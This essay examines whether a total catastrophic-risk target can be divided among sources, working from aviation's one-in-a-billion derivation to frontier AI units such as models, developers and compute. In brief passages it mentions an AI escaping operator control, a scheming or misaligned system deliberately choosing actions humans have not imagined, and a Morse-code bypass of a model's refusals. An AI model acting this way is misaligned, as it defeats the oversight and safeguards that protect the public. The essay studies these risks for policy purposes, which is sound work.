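# When a total risk target can be divided among its sources, and whether frontier AI meets the conditions

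## How a total risk target is divided, and what the division assumes

Risk apportionment means setting one limit on the risk of a stated harm and dividing that limit into shares, one for each source of the harm. The limit, called the total risk target, is the highest probability or rate of the harm that a regulator will accept from all sources together. The method suits engineering projects in which many teams build parts of one hazardous machine, because a team that knows its share can judge its own part without waiting for everyone else's analysis. Civil aviation has used it for decades, and writers on AI risk now cite aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour as an example of an explicit safety standard.

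### From one in a million to one in a billion

Early aircraft certification codes told designers what to build, without using probabilities. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes a rule that chain sprockets must have guards so that the chain cannot jam. Such rules suited the aeroplanes flying before the 1950s, whose systems were simple and mostly self-contained. Automatic landing in the early 1960s, and then Concorde, brought systems with far more connections between them. The authorities began to specify a level of safety instead, and left designers to show by analysis and test that they had reached it.

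*System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the reasoning behind Concorde's standard in an appendix. An advisory circular gives manufacturers one acceptable way of complying with a rule. According to the appendix, the British Civil Aviation Authority started from the accident record, which it put at about one severe accident per million flight hours, or 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. It estimated that roughly 10 percent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. Multiplying the two gives 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one accident in ten million hours, and the authority reasoned that Concorde's systems taken together should do better than that.

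For Concorde, the British authority capped the total risk from catastrophic failures but set no limit for any individual one, though it did set limits for less severe kinds of failure. During certification, it found that analysing every hazard to work out the total was onerous and somewhat impractical. So in its general code, the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, it assumed that an aeroplane has at most one hundred system-related failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total. One hundredth of 1 × 10⁻⁷ is 1 × 10⁻⁹, or one occurrence per billion flight hours.

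In this vocabulary, a failure condition is the state the aeroplane ends up in, whatever combination of broken parts caused it. One example is losing every cockpit display while flying on instruments.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and is blunter about the assumed figure of one hundred, which it calls arbitrary. It explains that regulators needed the assumption because nobody can say whether an aeroplane meets the 1 × 10⁻⁷ target until someone has analysed all its systems together numerically.

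The starting figure is also uncertain. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, applies the same 10 percent, and gets four per ten million. In Vincent's account, the objective of one per ten million is therefore a deliberate improvement on the record. In the FAA's account, the same objective holds systems roughly to their existing record. The two baselines differ by a factor of four but lead to the same target, which suggests that the target was a policy choice based loosely on the accident record and is not very precise.

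Each source's share is *A* × *f* / *N*, where *A* is the starting accident rate, *f* is the fraction due to the sources under control, and *N* is the number of sources. The formula is not specific to airliners. The FAA's 2011 circular on small aeroplanes, *AC 23 1309 1E*, applies the same calculation to the accident record of light single-engine aircraft in restricted visibility.

| Step | Large aeroplanes | Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds |
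|---|---|---|
| Accident rate per flight hour | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fraction due to aircraft systems | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Total risk target for systems | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic failure conditions assumed | 100 | 10 |
| Share for each condition | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two shares differ by a factor of a thousand, although both are numerical interpretations of the same phrase in the regulations, "extremely improbable". One in a billion comes from a calculation with particular inputs, so it is not a general measure of how safe a dangerous technology should be.

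### The FAA's limits on the number

The FAA adopted the British scheme in 1982 and has kept its values, but it applies them only to "statistically controllable" contributors, which seems to mean hazards whose frequency engineers can estimate and limit by design. This excludes much of what makes flying dangerous. The agency does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews and maintenance staff. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the probability of one. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

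An older rule, the fail-safe principle, also takes precedence over the number. A designer must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and no such failure may be catastrophic. A manufacturer with excellent evidence that a part fails once in a trillion hours would still have to redesign the system if losing that part alone would bring the aeroplane down. The agency allows a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree could not happen, but it forbids using probabilities to argue for the exception.

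The FAA also states that its values, including 1 × 10⁻⁹, "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Meeting the figure on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The agency keeps numbers from the Concorde era because aircraft designed under the whole approach, including fail-safe rules and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the approach as a whole, but it does not show how much of the safety came from dividing a total risk target.

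### The six premises

Without the details specific to aeroplanes, the derivation is an argument that the total risk stays within the target if every source keeps to its share. The argument requires six premises.

1. Someone can list the sources of the harm, or at least put a ceiling on how many there are.
2. The shares have a fixed unit of account.
3. That unit remains the same thing for as long as the share is in force.
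4. Someone can measure the rate at which each source produces the harm, or put an upper bound on it.
5. The shares add up to the total.
6. An authority can impose the shares.

Aviation's list comes from a functional hazard assessment. The manufacturer goes through the functions of the aeroplane and its systems and asks what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. This is manageable because functions are much easier to list than the ways a system can break. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but its failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict.

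Engineers assign each share of the target to a failure condition and express it per flight hour, averaged over the whole operating life of every aeroplane of the type. This limits the risk per hour flown but not the total number of accidents. A fleet that exactly met the 1 × 10⁻⁷ target and flew ten million hours a year would have, on average, one catastrophe caused by its systems every year, and two if it flew twice as much.

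Certification keeps the unit stable. The FAA approves a type design, and the manufacturer's evidence covers aeroplanes built, operated and maintained as approved. Anyone who modifies the design has to assess how the change affects the earlier safety analysis, though the assessment may be as short as a statement that the analysis still applies. Vincent regards this as a weak point. He finds no systematic process for checking that certification assumptions stay valid over the life of an aircraft type, though investigators may revisit them after an accident.

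Measurement looks like the hardest premise to meet, because no test programme will observe a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate such rates by combining figures for more frequent failures. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present no more than one thousandth of the time, and a second failure, which would be catastrophic only in combination with the first, occurs once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and tests and service records can provide some evidence for both figures. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so manufacturers also look for common causes that could produce both. The FAA concedes that data on component failures are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates, and it may accept a result within a factor of three of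 the limit.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so adding the shares cannot understate the total risk if each share is correct with all the other systems present and the list of sources is complete. But the FAA warns that failures that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic in combination, and a sum over the known catastrophic conditions will miss such a combination unless it is listed.

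The last premise is a matter of law. US statute requires the FAA to prescribe minimum standards for aircraft design. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a new airliner to identify the risks in its systems by a structured process and show that the systems meet the safety requirements. The binding text uses the words "extremely improbable", and the figure of 1 × 10⁻⁹ appears only in the guidance. Many manufacturers also want European approval, so the two regulators have brought their rules close together, and a manufacturer gains little by choosing one regulator over the other. It also helps that all one hundred shares belong to a single product and that one applicant is responsible for all of them.

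### Three hundred conditions instead of one hundred

A small calculation shows how the argument can fail with nobody breaking a rule. Suppose that an aeroplane really has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, and that each of them exactly meets its share:

300 × (1 × 10⁻⁹) = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The total is three times the target because the listing premise's ceiling of one hundred was too low. The other conditions still hold. The unit has not changed, the rates are correct, the addition is sound, and the regulator has enforced every share. Each team's analysis is in order, but none would reveal the excess, because the shortcut was designed so that nobody had to add up the total.

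Once the true count is known, the share is easy to correct by dividing 1 × 10⁻⁷ by 300, which gives about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The FAA allows for such a correction in its guidance on small aeroplanes, where it notes that a complex aircraft with considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions may have to meet lower probabilities. Overestimating the count does little harm. Thirty conditions at 1 × 10⁻⁹ each would total 3 × 10⁻⁸, well within the target, and the manufacturer would have paid for more reliability than the target required.

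The total can overshoot by the same amount even when the count is correct. If there are one hundred conditions and each is at 3 × 10⁻⁹, which the factor-of-three tolerance could allow, the total is again 3 × 10⁻⁷, this time because of imprecise measurement. Most conditions on a real aeroplane are presumably well below their limit, which would give the total some margin. But that margin comes from engineering practice, and the division does not guarantee it.

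### The same terms applied to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts a definition of general-purpose AI as systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore perform a variety of tasks. A frontier model is the trained program at the core of such a system. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. Other firms build products on the model or train it further for their own purposes, so the line between maker and user is less clear than it is between Boeing and an airline.

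Deployment means making a model available, whether on its own, inside an application or as an online service. It can also be internal, when a developer uses a model only within the company. The most advanced systems are often deployed internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know much less about how companies make internal deployment decisions than about public releases.

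A developer's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, sets out which dangers the company will test for and how it will respond to the results. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or for holding back a release. A threshold might concern how much help a model could give to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation's figure of 1 × 10⁻⁹, because developers use capability as a stand-in for risk and usually do not state how likely or how severe the harm is. They also find that the frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time and either do not add them up or do so only implicitly, which leaves a company that works this way without a total to divide.

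They are right that in aviation the FAA, not the individual company, sets the target, but they describe it as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The FAA does not want its figures read as accident frequencies.

"Catastrophic" also refers to much greater harm in frontier AI than in aviation. For the FAA, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. For frontier AI, the word in this report means mass deaths or comparable damage on the scale of a society, through routes such as AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Anyone setting a total risk target would need a more exact threshold, since a limit on events that kill a thousand people differs from a limit on events that kill a million.

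The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft therefore cannot be applied to AI by itself, because it depends on aviation's count of sources, unit, failure data and regulator. It remains to determine which of the six premises hold for frontier AI and, where one fails, whether a limit on catastrophic risk can still be divided another way among those who create the risk.

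## Whether the sources of catastrophic AI risk can be listed

Apportionment first assumes that someone can list the sources of the harm. A list is complete for a stated harm if every way the harm could happen falls under at least one entry. The entries may overlap. If two cover the same accident, adding their risks counts it twice, which only overstates the total. A gap in the list matters more, because nobody's share includes the missing risk.

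A taxonomy, a risk register and a list closed by assumption are all easy to mistake for a complete list. A taxonomy sorts dangers into categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it can be well organised and still cover only the dangers its compilers thought of. A risk register records the scenarios an organisation has identified. A list closed by assumption has a maximum number of entries that someone chose, such as the British aviation code's hundred catastrophic conditions, and that maximum is not evidence of how many sources there are.

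### Deriving failures from functions

Engineers can get close to a complete list of an aircraft's possible failures because its designers decide in advance what each system is for. A functional hazard assessment can therefore derive the failures from the functions. Wheel brakes, for example, can fail to brake, brake too weakly, brake on only one side, or brake without a command. The list may still miss some combinations of failures, but it misses few failures of single functions.

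Ziosi and colleagues review other established methods that similarly depend on a statement of what the system should do or on a breakdown of its parts. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to the parameters of a process to look for departures from the design intent. In a failure mode and effects analysis, the team divides the system into elements and asks how each could fail.

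*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so developers cannot derive a general-purpose model's behaviour from its design. The paper advises against relying on hazard analysis alone. Engineers also cannot divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, the way they can divide a power grid.

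Many of the worst outcomes also involve no failure in the ordinary sense. A model that gives a would-be poisoner accurate chemical advice is working well, and someone analyzing departures from its function would find nothing wrong. A developer can add the function "refuse dangerous requests" and list the ways refusal could fail, but those ways depend on what users try. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Unlike wind or metal fatigue, people who want to misuse a model will look for whatever the safety analysis left out.

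There is no agreement even on what should count as an entry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, says it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify. Its example is goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that differs from what its designers want. Safety researchers agree that this is a hazard, but the paper asks whether it is one in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is deliberately scheming. Two competent teams could therefore produce lists of very different lengths for the same model.

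### Searching aspect by aspect

The most detailed attempt to replace the list of functions comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use, traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. The version for AI starts from the properties, or "aspects", of a system, and divides them into four categories:

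- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the inputs, configurations and surroundings that let the system act, such as unrestricted internet access
- impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature that could suffer harm

Each category branches into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. Assessors take one group or aspect at a time, hold the rest of the system fixed, and ask what harm would become possible if it reached the highest level plausible for the system. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. Then they write out a causal chain between the aspect and the harm, working in either direction, and assign the outcome severity and likelihood bands.

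In the more thorough versions of the method, assessors also go through pairs of aspects, because some dangers exist only in combination. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system with advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network, which could plan attacks that would be impossible without all three. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Thirty aspects, for example, form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. For combinations of three or more, assessors instead catalogue threats that people already know of or can think up.

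This is a better search than picking the most discussed risks because it makes assessors look in places they would otherwise skip. It does not produce a complete list, and Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. They aim for broad coverage in the upper levels of the taxonomy and treat the hazards at the bottom as examples, which assessors must supplement for the system they are assessing. Assessors judge when they have examined an aspect enough and record their reasons. The paper reports favourable comments from expert reviewers but leaves it to later studies to measure how much of the hazard space assessors cover.

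The method's output is also hard to use for dividing a total risk. Its summary report gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall, so that milder scenarios do not dilute the worst ones. This is a sensible way to draw attention to the worst danger, but a system with one scenario at the top level gets the same headline result as a system with twenty, even though their total risks could be very different. A separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. An assessor could try to calculate a sum from this table, but it would cover only the scenarios that the team had written down.

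### Registers of what people already know

Many catalogues of AI risks exist. Ziosi and colleagues cite, among others, the AI Risk Repository, the AI Risk Atlas and MITRE ATLAS, which lists tactics for attacking AI systems. They also repeat a warning from Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness when no empirical data support it. For a risk register, Ziosi and colleagues want organisations to record the scope, the assumptions, the methods of identification and every later change. Such a record would help outsiders see where the organisation looked, although it cannot show what the search missed.

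Practice falls well short of this. Most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and many developers' safety frameworks focus more on what a model can do than on the tools and access it will have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 0 percent for identifying unknown risks, because it does not commit to open-ended testing, by the company or by outsiders, for new kinds of danger before release. The same framework scores 0 percent for justifying its exclusions, because it leaves out nuclear risks and manipulation without giving a reason. A developer could correct both faults without any scientific advance.

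Safety tests also focus mostly on known risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by how well people recognise and understand the risks they cover. It finds that 170 concern risks that researchers have already verified and only two concern entirely unforeseen behaviour. The second figure is partly expected, since someone usually has to foresee a danger before writing a test for it. Still, a model can pass nearly every available benchmark without anyone learning much about the risks missing from the list.

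### Imagining the missing events

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the list cannot be completed even in principle. It distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of not knowing the probabilities. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to recognise it. With frontier AI, nobody has yet thought of some of the events to which an analyst would want to assign probabilities. Probability theory requires events that someone can describe and tell apart, so the analyst cannot properly begin to calculate the risk.

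Their remedy is to imagine more events in a systematic way. One body writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters assigns it a probability and a loss. The first body then publishes the results, updates its overall estimate and writes another scenario. They model this on an existing US terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Because the underwriters are separate from the scenario writers, they can treat a vivid story sceptically and give it a very low probability.

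The formal argument divides total risk into three parts:

total risk = observed + imagined + unimagined

Each round of speculation moves an event from the unimagined part to the imagined part. If an imagined catastrophe has a yearly frequency λ and an average loss ξ, it adds λξ to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically, and has only a probability π of considering this catastrophe, will leave out (1 − π)λξ on average. Suppose the catastrophe would happen once in 500 years and cost $100 billion, so λξ is $200 million a year. If π is one quarter, the analyst's estimate will be too low by an average of $150 million a year.

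That is a good reason to write scenarios, but the result only compares speculating with not speculating, and this comparison leaves out the unimagined part. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this part stays unestimated. They add that speculating may make people overconfident, that new categories of risk may keep appearing, and that a misaligned AI system may deliberately choose actions that humans have not imagined. In their model, it makes sense to stop when another round of speculation would not be worth the effort, which could happen long before the list is complete.

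If the individual estimates are sound and do not overlap, the sum over a partial list of sources is a minimum for the total risk. A regulator could use that sum to show that the total exceeds a limit, but not that it is within the limit, which is what dividing a target is supposed to guarantee.

### A short list that leaves nothing out

One could object that this standard is too high. Aviation lists a few broad kinds of failure for each system, as it does for the windshear predictor, rather than every way an aircraft can break. Perhaps a short list of broad outcomes would be enough for AI too.

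Such a list is easy to construct from two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether someone deliberately used an AI system to cause the catastrophe. If not, the second is whether an AI system acted against the intentions of the people operating it. If the answer to both is no, the catastrophe came about in some other way, perhaps through many people using AI much as they intended. Every catastrophe involving AI therefore falls into one of three categories. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It describes them as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, but stricter definitions could make them both.

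As the objection says, a list can be complete without naming every scenario. In aviation, though, the list is short and an engineer can also test each entry. A manufacturer can use evidence about the windshear predictor's parts to estimate how often it will fail to work, and can redesign it if that rate is too high. "Deliberate misuse" has no comparable set of parts. To show that it stays within its share, an assessor would have to put an upper limit on the total risk from every method that a malicious person might use, including methods that nobody has thought of. The list of AI risks is complete, but the unknown methods still make an entry like this one hard to measure.

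Narrower categories are easier to test. Carpenter and colleagues suggest examples such as disruption of critical infrastructure, attacks on energy systems, biological risks and military escalation. A developer can at least examine how much a model helps with work on pathogens. But these four categories do not cover every source of risk, so the list needs a fifth entry for the rest.

Suppose a regulator sets a total risk target of 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or one catastrophe in ten thousand years, and gives each of the five entries an equal share of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the four named categories exactly meet their shares but the true risk from the fifth entry, everything else, is 8 × 10⁻⁵, the total is 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. That is 60% over the target, and no assessment of the named categories would reveal the excess. No team is responsible for a danger that nobody has identified, and nobody can test for it without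 knowing what to look for. Once someone identifies one of these dangers, it can have its own entry, but the remainder is as hard to assess as before.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians do have a way of estimating how much a list leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen. Ecologists can use it to judge how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The estimate is

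*n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a regulator has collected 50 reports of AI incidents: 24 of fraud, 15 of malware, 8 of impersonation, and one each of three other types. The estimated chance that the next report will be of a new type is 3/50, or 6 percent. Three of the 50 reports are the only ones of their type, so a report drawn at random from the 50 has a 3 in 50 chance of matching none of the other 49. The next report to arrive is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 50 reports instead of 49.

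This reasoning assumes that old and new reports are drawn from the same mix of types. Suppose a new model allows kinds of misuse that were impossible before, and these make up a fifth of later reports. The chance that the next report is of a new type becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 25 percent, although the estimate from the 50 reports is still 6 percent. The regulator could start counting again after each release, but if the first five reports were all of different types, the estimate would be 5/5, or 100 percent, which is too crude to be useful. Attackers who look for untried methods make the estimate even less reliable, because the types already on the list then influence which types come next.

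The available data would be a poor sample even if nothing changed. Many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these may reflect what attracts public attention more than what is most likely or most severe. The estimate also concerns the number of incidents, not their severity, so the unseen 6 percent could contain all the catastrophes. The formula can't produce an estimate for AI catastrophes alone, because none are on record and it would divide zero by zero.

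A regulator could still hold back part of the target for unlisted sources, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks. Its size would be a guess, as the British ceiling of one hundred was. In aviation, though, a badly wrong guess could have shown up as accidents over decades of flying. A regulator of frontier AI could not wait for such evidence, because it would consist of the catastrophes that the limit is meant to prevent.

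## What a share should be attached to: model, developer, use or year

Once a regulator has a list of hazards, however imperfect, it must still choose a unit of account for each share of the risk target. The unit consists of a holder, which is whatever the limit applies to, and a measure of exposure. In aviation, the holder is one failure condition on one type of aeroplane, and the exposure is a flight hour. For frontier AI, the holder could be a model, a developer or a pathway to harm, and the exposure could be a year, a task or a quantity of computing.

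A good unit should pass five tests:

- No risk falls under two shares, because each holder could then leave it to the other.
- Every risk that counts toward the total falls under some share.
- Someone controls each unit and can reduce its risk.
- Risk roughly follows the number of units, so that twice as many carry about twice the risk.
- Nobody can gain room under the limit by splitting one unit into several or merging several into one.

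### Aviation has no cap across types

The unit used in aviation is narrower than the regulator's objective. The FAA averages failure rates over a single type of aeroplane, but it wants catastrophic failure conditions to be so improbable that nobody expects one on any airliner to which the standard applies. It can rule only on applications for individual type certificates, so each manufacturer answers for its own type.

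Suppose an aircraft type will fly 50 million hours in total, and one of its failure conditions exactly meets the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The expected number of occurrences is 0.05, so the manufacturer can fairly say that it does not expect the event. If twenty types are in the same position, the expected total is one, and no rule limits that total.

Aviation can limit risk per flight hour without capping the total, because a passenger's risk per hour doesn't rise when a manufacturer introduces another aircraft type. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill people who never used the system, and a limit per unit of use would not protect them if use kept growing, so the total risk needs a cap.

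### Counting models

The model looks like the natural holder, since developers already test their models one by one. Suppose that the total risk target is 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year and there are ten models, so each gets a share of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Later there are 50 models, and the regulator has left the share unchanged:

50 × (1 × 10⁻⁵) = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year

The total is now five times the target, although every model complies. The regulator could cut the share to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but then each company's limit would tighten whenever a rival released another model, even for models that had already passed.

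If each model has its own share, a developer can also meet the limit by splitting a model, without reducing risk. In the example of ten models from ten developers, suppose one model carries a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times its share of 10⁻⁵. Its developer replaces it with five variants for different groups, such as programmers and researchers, each with a fifth of the users. If risk is proportional to use, each variant carries 8 × 10⁻⁶ and passes, but the developer's total risk is still 4 × 10⁻⁵.

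A regulator who noticed could divide the target again among the fourteen models now on the market. Each share would be about 7.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the variants would fail. But if the developer had shipped six variants, there would be fifteen models, each with a share of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. Each variant's risk would be a sixth of 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is also about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the developer would pass without making anything safer. Its nine rivals would each have lost a third of their allowance.

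The obvious remedy is to count all variants of a model as one model, but that requires a definition of "one model". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that anyone can write a good one. Developers make new systems by training an existing model further, combining models, or changing the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. A strict definition would count every small adjustment as a new model, while a loose one could miss important changes.

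Unreleased models make it harder to decide what should get a share. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Giving each version a share would increase the company's risk allowance as it experimented more, but ignoring them would leave out models that employees may already be using.

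The number of models is also a poor guide to the amount of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel may be at least as dangerous as one large model. Some risks don't come from a model's properties, as when a foreign government steals a powerful training method or a malicious employee sabotages the systems a company relies on for safety.

### Counting tasks or computing power

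A share per task would be the closest equivalent to aviation's flight hour. If people gave AI systems a trillion tasks a year, a target of 1 × 10⁻⁴ would allow an average risk of 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per task. That average would be of little use, because almost all the tasks would be harmless and a few could carry nearly all the risk. Someone planning an attack could also split the work into many requests that each look harmless, so assessing tasks one at a time could miss the danger.

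Users also have little control over the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model can acquire dangerous tendencies during training, and that its users will generally have little ability to detect them. A use has no natural boundary either. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which covered any AI decision with a material effect on access to things like jobs and loans. On their reading, a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

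Splitting is much less of a problem with training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. If the allowance is proportional to compute, a developer who divides one training run into five smaller ones gains nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, adds that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that whoever operates the computing facilities may be able to check the figure.

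But compute is a poor measure of risk. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when given more computing time to answer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that a proposed California law had set as its threshold. A proportional allowance would also be an odd safety rule, because it would allow the most risk to whoever ran the largest training runs.

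Even adding up the compute is uncertain. Developers often train models on text that other models have generated, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to generate that text should count. If the text came from another company's model, the same operations could be counted twice or not at all. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone and suggest that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding developers who need closer examination. That use is reasonable, but it doesn't make compute a good basis for dividing risk.

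### Counting developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law could then address everything the company does, including its security and its internal use of models. Much of their argument about whom a law should cover also applies to what a share should be attached to, though they do not propose dividing a risk target.

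The clearest advantage of attaching a share to the developer is control, because a company can change its security, staff vetting and release plans for all its models together. Anthropic did something similar on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Company conduct can also create risks that a test of the model would miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

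Companies can also split themselves up by spreading their research spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be conspicuous among the few firms at the frontier, which they put at five to ten in the United States. Courts already sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators have tests for whether several firms are under common control. No comparable law exists for deciding whether two models should count as one.

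Bommasani and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that generic thresholds based on the developer are generally undesirable. They mainly object to customary measures such as the number of employees. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by that measure, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI would exceed the threshold. A threshold based on AI spending avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't address their other example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed that a small organisation can build a hugely influential and potentially risky model.

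This objection matters more for shares than for ordinary regulation. A law can exempt small developers and still do some good, but a total risk target includes their risk even if they are unregulated. The regulator would have to set aside one share for all developers below the threshold, and nobody would control how much of it they used. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

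Apportionment also needs a rule for cases where a second company modifies a model and resells it. Otherwise both companies might count the resulting risk, or neither might. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that holding the original developer to a limit is most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held accountable instead. The simplest rule for apportioning the risk would assign it to the original developer unless another covered company has formally taken it on.

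### Anthropic's move from models to the company

Anthropic's own reporting has moved in this direction. Its *2025 pilot risk report* relied on evidence about one model, Claude Opus 4, and then had to set conditions under which the analysis would also cover later models. It found that Opus 4.1 met them. The company introduced periodic Risk Reports in February 2026, as part of a wider rewrite that had much to do with competition between developers.

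Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each release. The report describes Anthropic's "models and actions" on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, but covers an internal model only if Anthropic has decided it could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. This includes at least any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic assesses each threat separately, then gives an overall assessment, and may analyse similar models as a group.

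Periodic reports can fall behind new models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the claims in the February report covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. To fill such gaps, the policy requires Anthropic to publish an extra analysis of a single model when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Individual models are therefore still useful as triggers for new assessments, even though a share is better attached to the company.

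Whether a limit is reached can depend on whether it applies to each model or to the developer, as an episode in November 2026 shows. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A document dated the day before said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though with some uncertainty. Zinner observes that these statements can both be true. The episode would have called for a response under a limit on the company, but not under a limit on each model.

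Anthropic's reports show that a developer can organise a risk assessment by company, date and pathway, but they do not contain shares. The August report rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations as "low", up from "very low", and nobody can add such ratings across companies.

### A developer's year, with limits for each pathway

A year only measures the length of exposure, so a yearly share must also be assigned to someone, and the developer is the best available choice. Years do not overlap or leave gaps, and nobody can add extra ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but that making a biological weapon may take several years. If a model helps someone start in 2026 and the attack comes in 2029, a limit on harm within twelve months would miss it. The regulator could instead count the whole risk in the year the developer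 provided the help.

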